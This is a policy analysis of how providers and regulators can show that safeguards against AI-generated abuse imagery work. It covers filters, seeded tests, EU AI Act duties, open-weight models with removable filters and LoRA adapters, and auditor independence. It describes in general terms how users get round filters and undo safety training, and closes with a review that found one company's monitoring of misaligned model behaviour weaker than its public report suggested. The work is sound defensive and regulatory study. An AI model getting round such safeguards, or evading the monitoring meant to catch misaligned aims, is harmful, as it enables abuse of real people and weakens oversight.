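A useful record of refusal training includes results from the same prompts before and after training, the model versions tested, and the prompts the developer kept out of training. If refusals rise only on the training prompts, the model has probably learned those wordings and little else. A large improvement on unseen prompts is decent evidence that the training has an effect in ordinary use.

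The evidence that concept erasure works is weaker against a determined attacker. Kale and colleagues report that adversarial prompts can bring back erased concepts, and that erasure methods give only a probabilistic assurance that the knowledge is gone. The surest way to remove the influence of particular pictures is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which can be prohibitively expensive. Even retraining does not prevent concept composition, in which a model combines concepts it learned separately.

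### Filters on prompts and outputs

A prompt filter compares the request with a list of terms, or uses a classifier to estimate whether the user wants abuse material. It uses little computing power because it can stop a request before the model runs. Word lists miss disguised requests and block innocent ones. When Creţu's group searched captions for words about children, the search for "brat" also matched "celebration".

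A classifier can use context, but it needs realistic examples. Kale and colleagues point out that prompts invented by red teams may not resemble what offenders type.

An output classifier examines the picture itself, so it can catch abuse material that came from an innocent-looking prompt. But it can misjudge what it examines, especially a person's age. According to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reports that its detector of sexual content is about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools perform less well.

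A detector's accuracy can be misleading. If one picture in 100 is sexual, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A regulator needs to know the detector's recall (the share of prohibited pictures it catches) and the share of lawful pictures it wrongly blocks.

Both filters log each blocked request with the time, the filter's version and its threshold. Companies like to publish the total, but a regulator can infer very little from it. A fall from 50,000 blocks a month to 20,000 could mean that offenders gave up, that they found better ways to disguise their requests, or that somebody loosened the threshold. The log also doesn't record prohibited pictures that got through.

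A provider can measure how often its filters fail by seeding, which means regularly sending lawful test requests through the live service, such as attempts to undress consenting volunteers, and recording how many the filters stop. Because the provider knows whether the filters should stop each test request, it can calculate the miss rate without looking at any customer's pictures. Seeding works better than reviewing a random sample of delivered pictures, because prohibited ones may be too rare to show up in the sample. If they make up one in 100,000, reviewers who look at 10,000 pictures have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one.

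Providers also have to measure how often attempts get past their filters in combination, because multiplying the filters' separate miss rates may understate the total. If a prompt filter misses 10% of attempts and an output classifier misses 5%, only 0.5% should get past both, provided the failures are independent. But a disguised prompt that gets past the first filter might also lead to an ambiguous picture that the classifier misses. In the worst case, 5% of attempts would get through.

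### Abuse detection across an account

Account-level detection looks for patterns in a user's refused prompts. One refused prompt may be a joke or a mistake, but forty variations of it in an hour suggest a deliberate attempt to get around the refusal. The provider may then slow the user down, suspend the account or link it to earlier suspended accounts through a shared payment card or device.

The important record is how many prohibited attempts each suspended account made before the provider suspended it. A regulator can use this and the safeguards' failure rate per attempt to estimate a persistent user's chance of success. An average isn't enough, because a provider that usually suspends people after 20 attempts may have let a few make 2,000, and those few are the most likely to have succeeded. The regulator can check the record with test accounts that the provider doesn't know about.

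This safeguard fails when an attacker opens several accounts or spreads the attempts over weeks. It also works badly when a business customer sends requests from thousands of users through one account, because the provider can't tell which user is asking. Kale and colleagues recommend that companies join programmes for sharing signals about offenders, which would help when a suspended user moves to a competitor. But sharing also spreads mistakes, so a person whom one company wrongly flags could lose access to several services.

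### Reports and corrections

No filter catches everything, so a provider also needs a way for victims, users and hotlines to report abuse material. The provider then has to find the cause, change the system and check that the change worked. It should record the date of each step and the result of a repeat test with new prompts.

LAION's account of its clean-up is a rare public record that gives the date each hash list arrived and the number of matches. It also shows that LAION took the data offline on 19 December 2023 and released the corrected version on 30 August 2024. LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. It has a point, because a provider can't start correcting a problem that nobody has told it about. A regulator should measure a provider's speed from when the provider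 received a usable report or should have spotted the misuse itself.

A system may generate few reports because it is safe or because nobody can find the reporting form. Victims often don't know which system made the picture. A watermark can help identify it if the watermark survives. A provider could also keep a perceptual hash of each output for a limited time. If a hotline later found an abuse image, the provider could check whether its system had made it, without having stored the picture. Kale and colleagues suggest measuring how robust safeguards are by tracing circulating material back to its source models. This would reveal failures that the provider's filters missed, but only for material that somebody finds.

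### An argument from claim to evidence

Engineers who build railways or nuclear plants often write a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The same format would suit a single safeguard.

Suppose a provider claims that the output classifier in its hosted photo editor stops at least 95% of the sexual images of real adults that the model would otherwise deliver. The figures below are invented.

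| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture goes through the classifier | Matching counts of pictures made and pictures checked, for the website, app and programming interface | One route where the counts differ |
| The model makes such pictures when the classifier is off | 400 prohibited pictures in 1,000 attempts with volunteers' photographs | Too few successes to measure an effect |
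| The classifier stops nearly all of them | The same attempts with the classifier on, after which 8 prohibited pictures reach the user | A second judge who finds pictures that the first one missed |
| The result holds against known tricks | A separate search by skilled testers | One trick that works repeatedly |
| Customers use the version that was tested | A dated log of changes, with a retest after each | A looser threshold introduced after the test |

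The classifier let through 8 of 400 prohibited pictures, or 2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 4%, which still supports the claim. The test with the classifier off is essential because it shows how many prohibited pictures the classifier stopped. If the model had made only 10 without the classifier, getting 8 with it would look just as good to a customer, but the classifier would have stopped only 2.

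For CSAM, an authorised laboratory would have to run the middle steps, or the provider would have to use lawful proxies. If the provider uses proxies, the argument must also show that proxy results predict results on CSAM, which is still unproven. A safety case makes that gap visible, which is its main advantage over a folder of policies and test reports. Its main danger is that the provider writes it already knowing the conclusion it wants, so a regulator should read the right-hand column first.

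### Fixing the "state of the art" at a date

Under recital 12 of the EU rule, adequate safeguards must align with state-of-the-art measures. A court deciding a case in 2029 about a system released in 2026 will need to know which measures were state of the art in 2026.

The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human wrote *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with companies including Amazon's cloud business, Hugging Face and Stability AI. It sets out voluntary principles for developing, deploying and maintaining AI models. Under these principles, developers should remove CSAM from training data, address the risk of training on both depictions of children and adult sexual content, and stress-test their models during development. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also committed to the principles. A company that signed in 2024 would find it hard to argue in 2026 that these measures were unknown.

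However, the commitments are loose. Meta (2024) adopted them "to be applied as appropriate". Thorn and All Tech Is Human define a safety assessment as checking whether a model meets predetermined criteria, but the definition does not specify the criteria.

The companies also promised to report their progress. Portnoff and Simpson collected reports from 11 of them for the year to April 2025, either through a survey or as links to reports that the companies had published themselves. Thorn did not audit any of it. As a record of what companies say they do, the collection is useful. As evidence of effect, it is thin:

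- Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets, but did not disclose how well its classifiers perform. It offered no image-generating model of its own.
- Civitai, which hosts other people's models, had no gap between its commitment and its practice on training data, because it trains no models.
- Meta reported filtering all its datasets except those that people had fully reviewed and those from platforms with standard measures against CSAM. Its criteria include what a platform publicly claims to do. Since some of the CSAM in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media, that exemption deserves a closer look.

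Public documentation also provides little evidence that safeguards work. Kale and colleagues checked 14 widely used image and video generators and found that five had no public model card (a short document describing a model and its risks). Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models reported an evaluation for CSAM. The other companies may have good safeguards that they don't describe, and too much detail would help offenders choose the weakest system. But an authority can't use public documentation to establish the state of the art when so little of it exists.

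A better method would be a dated register, which the Commission or a standards body could update each year. For every safeguard, it would give the best demonstrated performance, the test used and the cost. The authority would judge a release by the register in force at the time, and a provider's later corrections by the current one. The register should include published research as well as common practice.

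Some entries would be easy, such as matching training data against several hotlines' hash lists. This was clearly feasible by August 2024, when LAION, an organisation with limited resources, had done it for billions of links. Filtering out all pictures of children is a much harder case. Creţu's group needed eight high-end processors for nine days to screen 34 million pictures, and a more sensitive method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days through the commercial services they tried. The filtered models still produced the proxy picture within a dozen attempts. Such filtering may be the most advanced measure available, but a regulator shouldn't require it of everyone until somebody shows a larger benefit.

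### Must providers keep the records?

Existing rules mostly do not require providers to produce evidence that their safeguards work. Article 5 of the AI Act contains no such duty, and an ordinary image generator falls outside the Act's documentation and quality-management rules for high-risk systems. Three other sets of rules produce some of this evidence, but each leaves a large gap.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to document how they trained and tested the model and how they filtered the data. It mostly exempts open-source models, and it doesn't cover the prompt filter, account rules or complaints system of an app that another company builds on the model.

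The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess their risks, reduce them and undergo audits. If an AI system is part of such a platform, Recital 32 of the EU's amending regulation makes the resulting documents the starting point for assessing the system, but a small nudification app has no such documents.

US law requires companies to report CSAM and keep material related to their reports. This preserves evidence of abuse that a company has noticed, but not of abuse that its filters missed.

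These gaps give a careless provider more reason not to test its safeguards or keep the results. If a system changes every week, an authority that has to rely on its own tests may also find that the version it wants to examine no longer exists.

The guidelines could help a little by stating that an authority may draw adverse conclusions when a provider can't produce evidence that a careful company would have. But guidelines can't create a new duty, so the proper remedy is to amend the Act. The Act already contains a modest precedent: a provider that relies on an exception to the high-risk category must write down its reasons before release and show them to an authority on request. A similar rule could require every provider of a capable image generator to keep its safety case, test results, change log and correction records for several years. For a small company with a simple product, these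 might amount to a few pages and a spreadsheet. The law should also treat a failure that the provider promptly found and fixed more leniently than one it never looked for, so that providers aren't discouraged from testing.

### Logging and privacy

The strongest objection to such records is that they could harm users. Prompts can reveal a person's sexuality, health or private fantasies, and uploaded photographs often show people who have never heard of the service. A company that stored everything would attract hackers and blackmailers, and people might stop making lawful images because they felt watched. Stored outputs could also include CSAM, which the company may have no right to keep.

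These concerns remain under the AI Act because EU data protection and privacy law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act. Recital 12 allows for tracking and reporting misuse only "in full compliance" with that law. A provider therefore can't treat Article 5 as general permission to log.

Regulators can judge whether safeguards work from seeded tests, comparisons with a safeguard switched off, version histories and repair dates, none of which requires customers' prompts. Counts of refusals and suspensions can be anonymous. Only account-level detection and investigations of particular incidents need information about identifiable users.

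For those purposes, the provider could keep the content of flagged requests and delete the rest quickly. This would still affect many innocent people. Suppose users send 10 million prompts a day, 1,000 of which are real attempts to make abuse material. A filter that catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts would flag 900 real attempts and about 10,000 innocent prompts. More than nine out of ten flagged prompts would come from people doing nothing wrong, such as artists, sex educators or parents describing a beach holiday. A flag should therefore expire within days unless a person confirms it or the account shows a repeated pattern.

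Article 4a of the amended Act is a possible model for stricter rules. It lets providers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must pseudonymise the data where possible, restrict and document access, delete the data when the work is finished, and record why they needed it. Article 4a doesn't cover abuse detection, so legislators would have to write a separate provision. They would also have to change the condition that bars other parties from access, so that a provider could pass a confirmed case to the police or a hotline and let an authority inspect a sample.

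A privacy advocate could still object that any such log will grow, because police and governments will find other uses for it. That risk is real, and a promise of good behaviour doesn't remove it. The law would have to forbid other uses and set a retention limit short enough to leave little to misuse. Some offenders will then escape because a victim comes forward months later, after the log has been deleted. That seems an acceptable drawback for records about individual users, but there is no similar reason to delete the test results.

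## Open-weight models and modified copies

A company can report refusal counts, account suspensions and repair dates only because it runs the system on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over the filters and most of that evidence, and it can't recall downloaded copies. The developer therefore has to do most of the prevention before publication, or someone further down the supply chain has to take it over.

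*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models from 2022. One company kept its model on its own servers, filtered the training data, screened prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee's group knows of no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of particular people at scale. Four months later, another company published its model's weights with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier that blocked sexual images. People who downloaded it could easily switch the classifier off, and nobody could enforce the terms of use. Modified versions became effective tools for making non-consensual intimate images. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights.

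### From developer to user

Suppose a company trains an image model and publishes the weights. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on pornography and uploads the LoRA adapter to a model-sharing site. A small firm downloads the model and the adapter, adds a website and a payment page, and sells a nudification service. A customer then uploads a photograph of a colleague to generate a fake nude image.

| Who | What they can prevent | Evidence they hold | Main duty in the EU |
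|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sexual content in the training data, weak refusal training, a premature release | Training records and tests before release | Article 5 safeguards duty, if it supplies an AI system |
| Fine-tuner | The specialisation | Training images and settings | Article 5 if the supply is commercial, otherwise criminal law |
| Model-sharing site | Easy access to the adapter | Uploads, account details, download counts | Digital Services Act |
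| Nudification service | Every image it makes | Prompts, photographs, payments | Article 5 purpose ban |
| User | The request | Files on their own device | Mostly criminal law |

Nudification websites receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month, according to a count that Mai and colleagues cite. Nudification services are the easiest case in law because their advertising usually proves their purpose, but in practice the operator may be anonymous or outside the EU.

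The developer's position is less clear. The law firm memo *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, from Paul, Weiss, points out that the AI Act's exclusion for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so an open-source licence does not exempt the developer. But Article 5 applies to AI systems, and according to the Act's original preamble, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the weights could therefore argue that it never placed a system on the market. However, recital 12 of the amending regulation mentions "open-source releases", which would make little sense if the ban never applied to them. The Commission's final guidelines should settle the point, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty, and release a model without a filter, by leaving out the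 interface.

The hobbyist may also fall outside Article 5. The Act covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free of charge, and sharing an adapter for fun may not count as one. For high-risk systems, anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, and the original provider must normally hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. Article 5 has no equivalent rule, so a firm that builds a photo editor on a published model has no right under that article to the developer's test results.

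The EU ban on AI nudification apps does not cover people who use them for personal, non-professional purposes, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes such use. A teenager who uses an app to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would have to be dealt with under national criminal law. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) therefore overstates the ban when it reports that it covers anyone who uses an app to make these images.

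Criminal law can also apply to the people responsible for a model. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, examined German law on CSAM using hypothetical cases. They conclude that the user is generally the main offender, but that the individual responsible for the model may be liable for assisting. That person is liable only if they acted with at least conditional intent, which roughly means accepting that the crime might happen. The model's purpose and the quality of its content moderation also affect liability. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the person at risk would be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative. Two of the prosecutors who might bring such cases led the legal analysis, which gives it some weight, but it interprets statutes and is no substitute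 for court decisions.

Evidence becomes scarcer as a model passes from one party to the next. A developer can require contact details before a download, which records who obtained the model but not what they did with it. Mai and colleagues note that hosts' download counts and labels offer only indirect clues, that uploaders can falsify the labels, and that a model can no longer be traced once it moves to a private channel. Findings are mixed on whether a watermark in the model's output survives fine-tuning.

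### What counts as a significant modification

Under paragraph 1a, the safeguards duty covers only outcomes that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". The phrase could refer to the effort a user makes or to how much the system changes. Minnesota's nudification law uses a test of effort and skill, exempting services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" by a human. The EU's wording fits the amount of change to the system slightly better, but "significant" could describe either that or the user's effort.

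Switching off a bundled filter is not a significant modification on either reading. The weights stay the same, and the user may only have to change a setting or delete a line of code. Under Recital 12, safeguards should also withstand foreseeable circumvention that involves no significant modification. An authority should therefore test a downloadable system with the removable filter off and credit the developer only for the protection that remains. A developer could reply that editing code is technical work, but that would be more persuasive if the filter were built so deeply into the model that removing it took real expertise.

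A downloaded adapter is much harder to classify. The user only has to add a file, but somebody else trained that file, and it may completely change the model's behaviour. Counting only the user's effort would make a developer responsible for anything that strangers could train its model to do. But if any change to the weights counted as significant, a developer could publish a model trained heavily on sexual content and blame whoever added a person's face.

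It would be more sensible to ask what the adapter added. Mai and colleagues cite a proposal that liability for a fine-tuned model should depend on whether the fine-tuning introduced a harmful capability that the original lacked. Suppose testers ask a photo-editing model to undress consenting volunteers, and it succeeds in 2 of 1,000 attempts without an adapter and 600 of 1,000 with one. In that case, the adapter's maker supplied the capability. If the figures were 500 and 600, the original model was already dangerous, and its developer should be held responsible for that.

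This comparison works less well for an adapter that contains only a person's likeness. The original model may easily generate realistic sexual images but be unable to reproduce the victim's likeness in any test. Adding that likeness takes little training data or computing power. A court should hesitate to call this a significant modification when the developer left the sexual content in and could foresee that users would add faces. The opposite view is also defensible, since the user needs newly trained weights.

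Training a whole model further on a large new collection of images is a significant change on any reading. It creates a different product, and whoever does it becomes responsible for that product if they place it on the market. The dispute is likely to be about whether the original model already had the dangerous capability. This is easier to check when the original weights are public, because the authority can download them and test both versions. A hosted service may have replaced the old version long ago.

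A system can generate abuse material even if none of its parts is an abuse generator by itself. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general tool for repainting part of a picture, used together with an adapter that depicts one person. A firm that combines the two in an app is the provider of the combined system, and its customers don't have to modify anything. If a private user combines them at home, there may be no provider for the authority to hold responsible.

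### What a developer can still correct

Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation makes one allowance for open models. When people get round the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures must be reasonable for the specific system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This reflects the fact that a developer can't repair a copy on somebody else's computer.

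But the allowance appears in the sentence on correction. The recital's test for preventive measures has no similar concession, although those measures must also be reasonable for the specific system. A developer that chooses an irreversible release should therefore need stronger evidence beforehand. To get that evidence, it could first offer the model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only after fixing what it can.

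After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still release a safer version, withdraw the old one from its official page, warn the firms that build on it, and ask hosts to remove dangerous copies. An authority could reasonably expect all four steps within days of a credible report.

### What researchers found on model-sharing sites

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 publicly available model variants that uploaders to one large platform had tagged as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. About 80% of the variants were LoRA adapters. Some of the "celebrities" were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of 2,083 variants on two platforms, 96% depicted women.

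The study is often summarised as finding 35,000 deepfake tools, which is fair if "deepfake" means any realistic image of a real person, sexual or not. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate how many variants were meant for sexual images, because the platform banned sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The researchers made no images, so they could not check what each variant could produce. Their count also excludes adapters that people trade privately. Mai and colleagues cite a study of one online forum, where 55.8% of nudification targets were not celebrities, and few of those victims would appear under a celebrity tag.

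The platforms' rules had gaps. The larger host of these variants banned sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual preview images. The other platform required consent from the people represented, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 variants depicting real people there and no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined.

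Rules against models of children seemed to work better. The researchers found no models for photorealistic images of minors on the larger platform, which had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. This is only modest evidence of success, because a search of public labels would miss a disguised model. Platforms could also take simple action against repeat uploaders. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

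Kamachee's group compared ten popular families of open-weight video models by their shares of search results on general and sexual forums, to see whether the choice of original model matters. One family had 16% of the results on general forums and 40% on sexual ones, while another had 4.4% and 0.2%. Differences this large suggest that developers' choices affect misuse, although picture quality and ease of use could also explain them. The researchers also had to assume that interest in sexual content in general is a good guide to interest in non-consensual content.

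### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Users can teach a model what data filtering left out, so some researchers try to build models that stop working properly when fine-tuned for a forbidden purpose. Kale and colleagues trace this idea to "self-destructing" classifiers, and other researchers have since adapted it to image generators.

*Patronus* (2025) describes one such method, which trains the model to prepare it for an attacker who fine-tunes it on unsafe images. The training program scores how the model handles a set of unsafe evaluation images, then adjusts the weights so that even after an attack the model produces a featureless image instead of a recognisable one. The method protects both the network that removes noise and the decoder, which turns the model's compressed internal result into a finished image.

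Making models resist harmful fine-tuning has several problems when applied to CSAM. It usually needs examples of the material it is meant to block, which a developer can't lawfully collect. Developers would also want to allow harmless fine-tuning on pictures of children, and perhaps separately on adult sexual content, while blocking the two together. Kale and colleagues describe that as largely unexplored. They also find few methods designed to stop harmful LoRA adapters, even though adapters are the usual way to specialise an image model. Attackers can easily reverse many safety measures that developers add through fine-tuning. Resistance to fine-tuning is a promising research topic, but an authority couldn't yet require it of every developer as a proven safeguard.

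Imperfect resistance to retraining could still be useful. Testers could measure how much longer it takes to teach a lawful stand-in for the forbidden concept to a protected model than to an unprotected one. If a job that took an hour now takes a specialist several weeks, most people will give up. The developer could also show much more easily that the remaining misuse requires significant modification. That gives developers a good reason to invest in resistance, provided the tests include adapters and other methods that attackers use.

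### Who should carry the duty?

Kamachee and colleagues put much of the responsibility on developers. They argue that developers foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced when they train a realistic video model on unfiltered sexual content, add too few safeguards and publish the weights. The developer is also the last party able to protect every copy. Critics can reply that offenders already have capable models, so a new duty would burden careful developers and stop few criminals. This reply is strong for still images but weaker for video, because offenders have a reason to switch to new video models as the quality improves. Kamachee and colleagues add that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people get past them. That seems right, since many people who misuse these tools have no technical training.

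Duties on hosts and app stores would apply where many people find the tools. On 2 December 2026, the Commission sent information requests under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to Stanciuc, the companies have to describe the part their services play in spreading nudification apps, along with any countermeasures they have taken. The Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Smaller model-sharing sites must act on notices of illegal content but have no general duty to search for it.

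Hosts could act before they receive complaints. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that testing every upload with prompts would be too slow and expensive, but a host could screen adapters without generating images. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent before a host accepts a model of a real person. App stores face a different difficulty because nudification uses the same operations as ordinary photo editing, but a reviewer can test an app on a consenting volunteer's photograph.

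The main objection to banning models is that they will move elsewhere. Kamachee's group found a site devoted to archiving models that a larger platform might remove. Hosts also have no equivalent of the shared hash lists used for images, and methods for recognising an altered model are still unreliable. If a victim reports a model, the most direct way to check the complaint would be to generate more intimate images of that victim. These are good reasons to expect some banned models to remain available, but they don't justify leaving such models on large public sites where anyone can find them with a search.

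A narrower approach would make only the people who create or supply specialised copies liable. This is the fairest rule in simple cases, because those people deliberately added the harmful capability, and it resembles the intent-based offences in British law. It also protects developers from liability for whatever strangers do with their models. But many uploaders are anonymous, and the rule fails when users combine parts that are harmless on their own or when the original model could already produce abuse material without specialisation. The user is still guilty in those cases, but holding the user liable after the image is made does not prevent it.

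Defenders of open release point out that published weights let independent researchers examine a model, let small firms build products without a large company's permission, and let people edit private photographs without sending them to a server. Much of the safety research on image models, including the work on screening adapters, depends on open weights. Defenders also argue that regulators should count only the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. That test is sensible but hard to apply here, because an ordinary experiment would involve asking participants to try to commit a crime. Kale and colleagues cite work from the AI safety community that identifies AI-generated CSAM as an area where the added risk is immediate and measurable. The case for openness therefore supports publishing models with little sexual content more than it supports publishing them with no precautions.

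The fairest way to divide responsibility would be by what each party controls. Developers should answer for the training data and pre-release testing, fine-tuners for what they add, and services for the complete product they run. Kale and colleagues also want regulators to examine the makers of fine-tuning software, whom most discussions of the supply chain leave out. The biggest gap in EU law concerns medium-sized model-sharing sites, which are too small for the strictest platform rules but can distribute an adapter thousands of times before anyone complains. Legislators could require these sites to screen adapters before publication, keep uploaders' details for a limited period, and demand proof of consent for models of real people. Small archives and research collections could have lighter rules, as long as they removed reported models quickly.

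## What makes an audit independent

Developers, fine-tuners and services each keep records on the part of the supply chain they control, and they all want their records to look good. A regulator with a small staff can't check all of these records, but it could rely partly on audits. In an audit, an outsider compares a company's claims with the evidence, using criteria fixed in advance, and signs a conclusion that others can rely on.

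### How an audit differs from other checks

When a company tests its own system, its staff choose what to test, run the tests and decide who sees the results. They know the system best, so the tests may be excellent, but outsiders can't judge their quality. In a commissioned red team, outsiders attack the system, but the company usually decides how long they have and what happens to the results. OpenAI describes the outside testing it arranges, including for GPT-5, as open-ended work in which each team applies its own methods to a particular capability. This is a good way to find unexpected problems, but it doesn't establish whether a system meets a standard.

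A certifier checks a company or product against a published standard and issues a certificate. If the standard covers management procedures, the certifier might not examine any images.

A regulator's inspectors can compel answers and act on them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNBC report, quotes the banking law scholar Julie Andersen Hill comparing bank examiners with AI evaluators. She says examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or change its management, but the evaluators AI companies now invite into their offices can only investigate and report. An audit can therefore give a regulator evidence, but it can't replace the regulator.

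### Audits that the law requires

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it won't.

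The first of these audit reports became public in late 2024. Critics object that the platform chooses its own auditor and can remove confidential material from the published version, although the authorities receive the full text. A deeper problem is that the Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks but sets no benchmark for judging them. Auditors have had to develop their own criteria, so two careful auditors could reach different opinions about the same platform. An audit of the AI Act's safeguards duty would have the same weakness until somebody writes a test standard.

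Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, goes beyond the Californian and New York laws by requiring independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty covers developers of the most advanced models if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

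From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer complied and include recommendations. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists further rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.

Two features of the Illinois law would not suit abuse material. Auditors check whether a developer complies with a framework it wrote itself about catastrophic risks, so the audit depends heavily on what the developer chose to promise. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Such standards exist for company accounts but not yet for image filters.

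### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result, but a platform that dislikes an opinion can still hire someone else next year. Good evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that somebody might repeat the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

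AI companies still choose their own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admitted pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work.

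Refusing payment helps make an auditor independent, but it isn't enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, accepted only free use of the models for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent. That seems too harsh on METR's work, which includes several published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But a law also has to work for auditors who would be less willing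 to publish such findings.

Ownership can also compromise an auditor's independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Even so, an assessor should not audit a company while discussing a sale to it.

For abuse material, the best arrangement would probably be close to the one in Gujarat. An authority would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each provider and pay them from a levy on the industry. The provider could object to an auditor who had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. This would take the authority some work, and the audits would be poor if the authority chose the listed auditors badly.

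### What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor who is allowed to examine only the website can truthfully approve a service whose programming interface has no filter. An audit's independence therefore depends as much on its scope and the auditor's access as on who pays for it, and at AI companies both scope and access still depend largely on the company's agreement.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's terms for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of test transcripts. OpenAI approves the individual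 staff members and decides whether they may see anything more. Transluce is unpaid, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

A company can also decline testing altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An agreement between a company and an assessor is better than nothing, but a regulator can't base enforcement on it. The law should guarantee access, as Article 37 does.

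An audit of an image service should at least cover the complete product on every route customers use, the change log, the reports of misuse and the staff who handled them. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face makes a related point about AI agents in EconoTimes, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. The auditor should be free to look beyond this minimum, because a careless provider would know from a fixed list which parts to tidy up.

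### Who decides what the public learns

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that outside evaluators would have editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). A third source said that what a company considers most secret can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

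A METR review from October 2026 shows what readers can miss when a company withholds evidence from its public report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. An equally honest reviewer who saw only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

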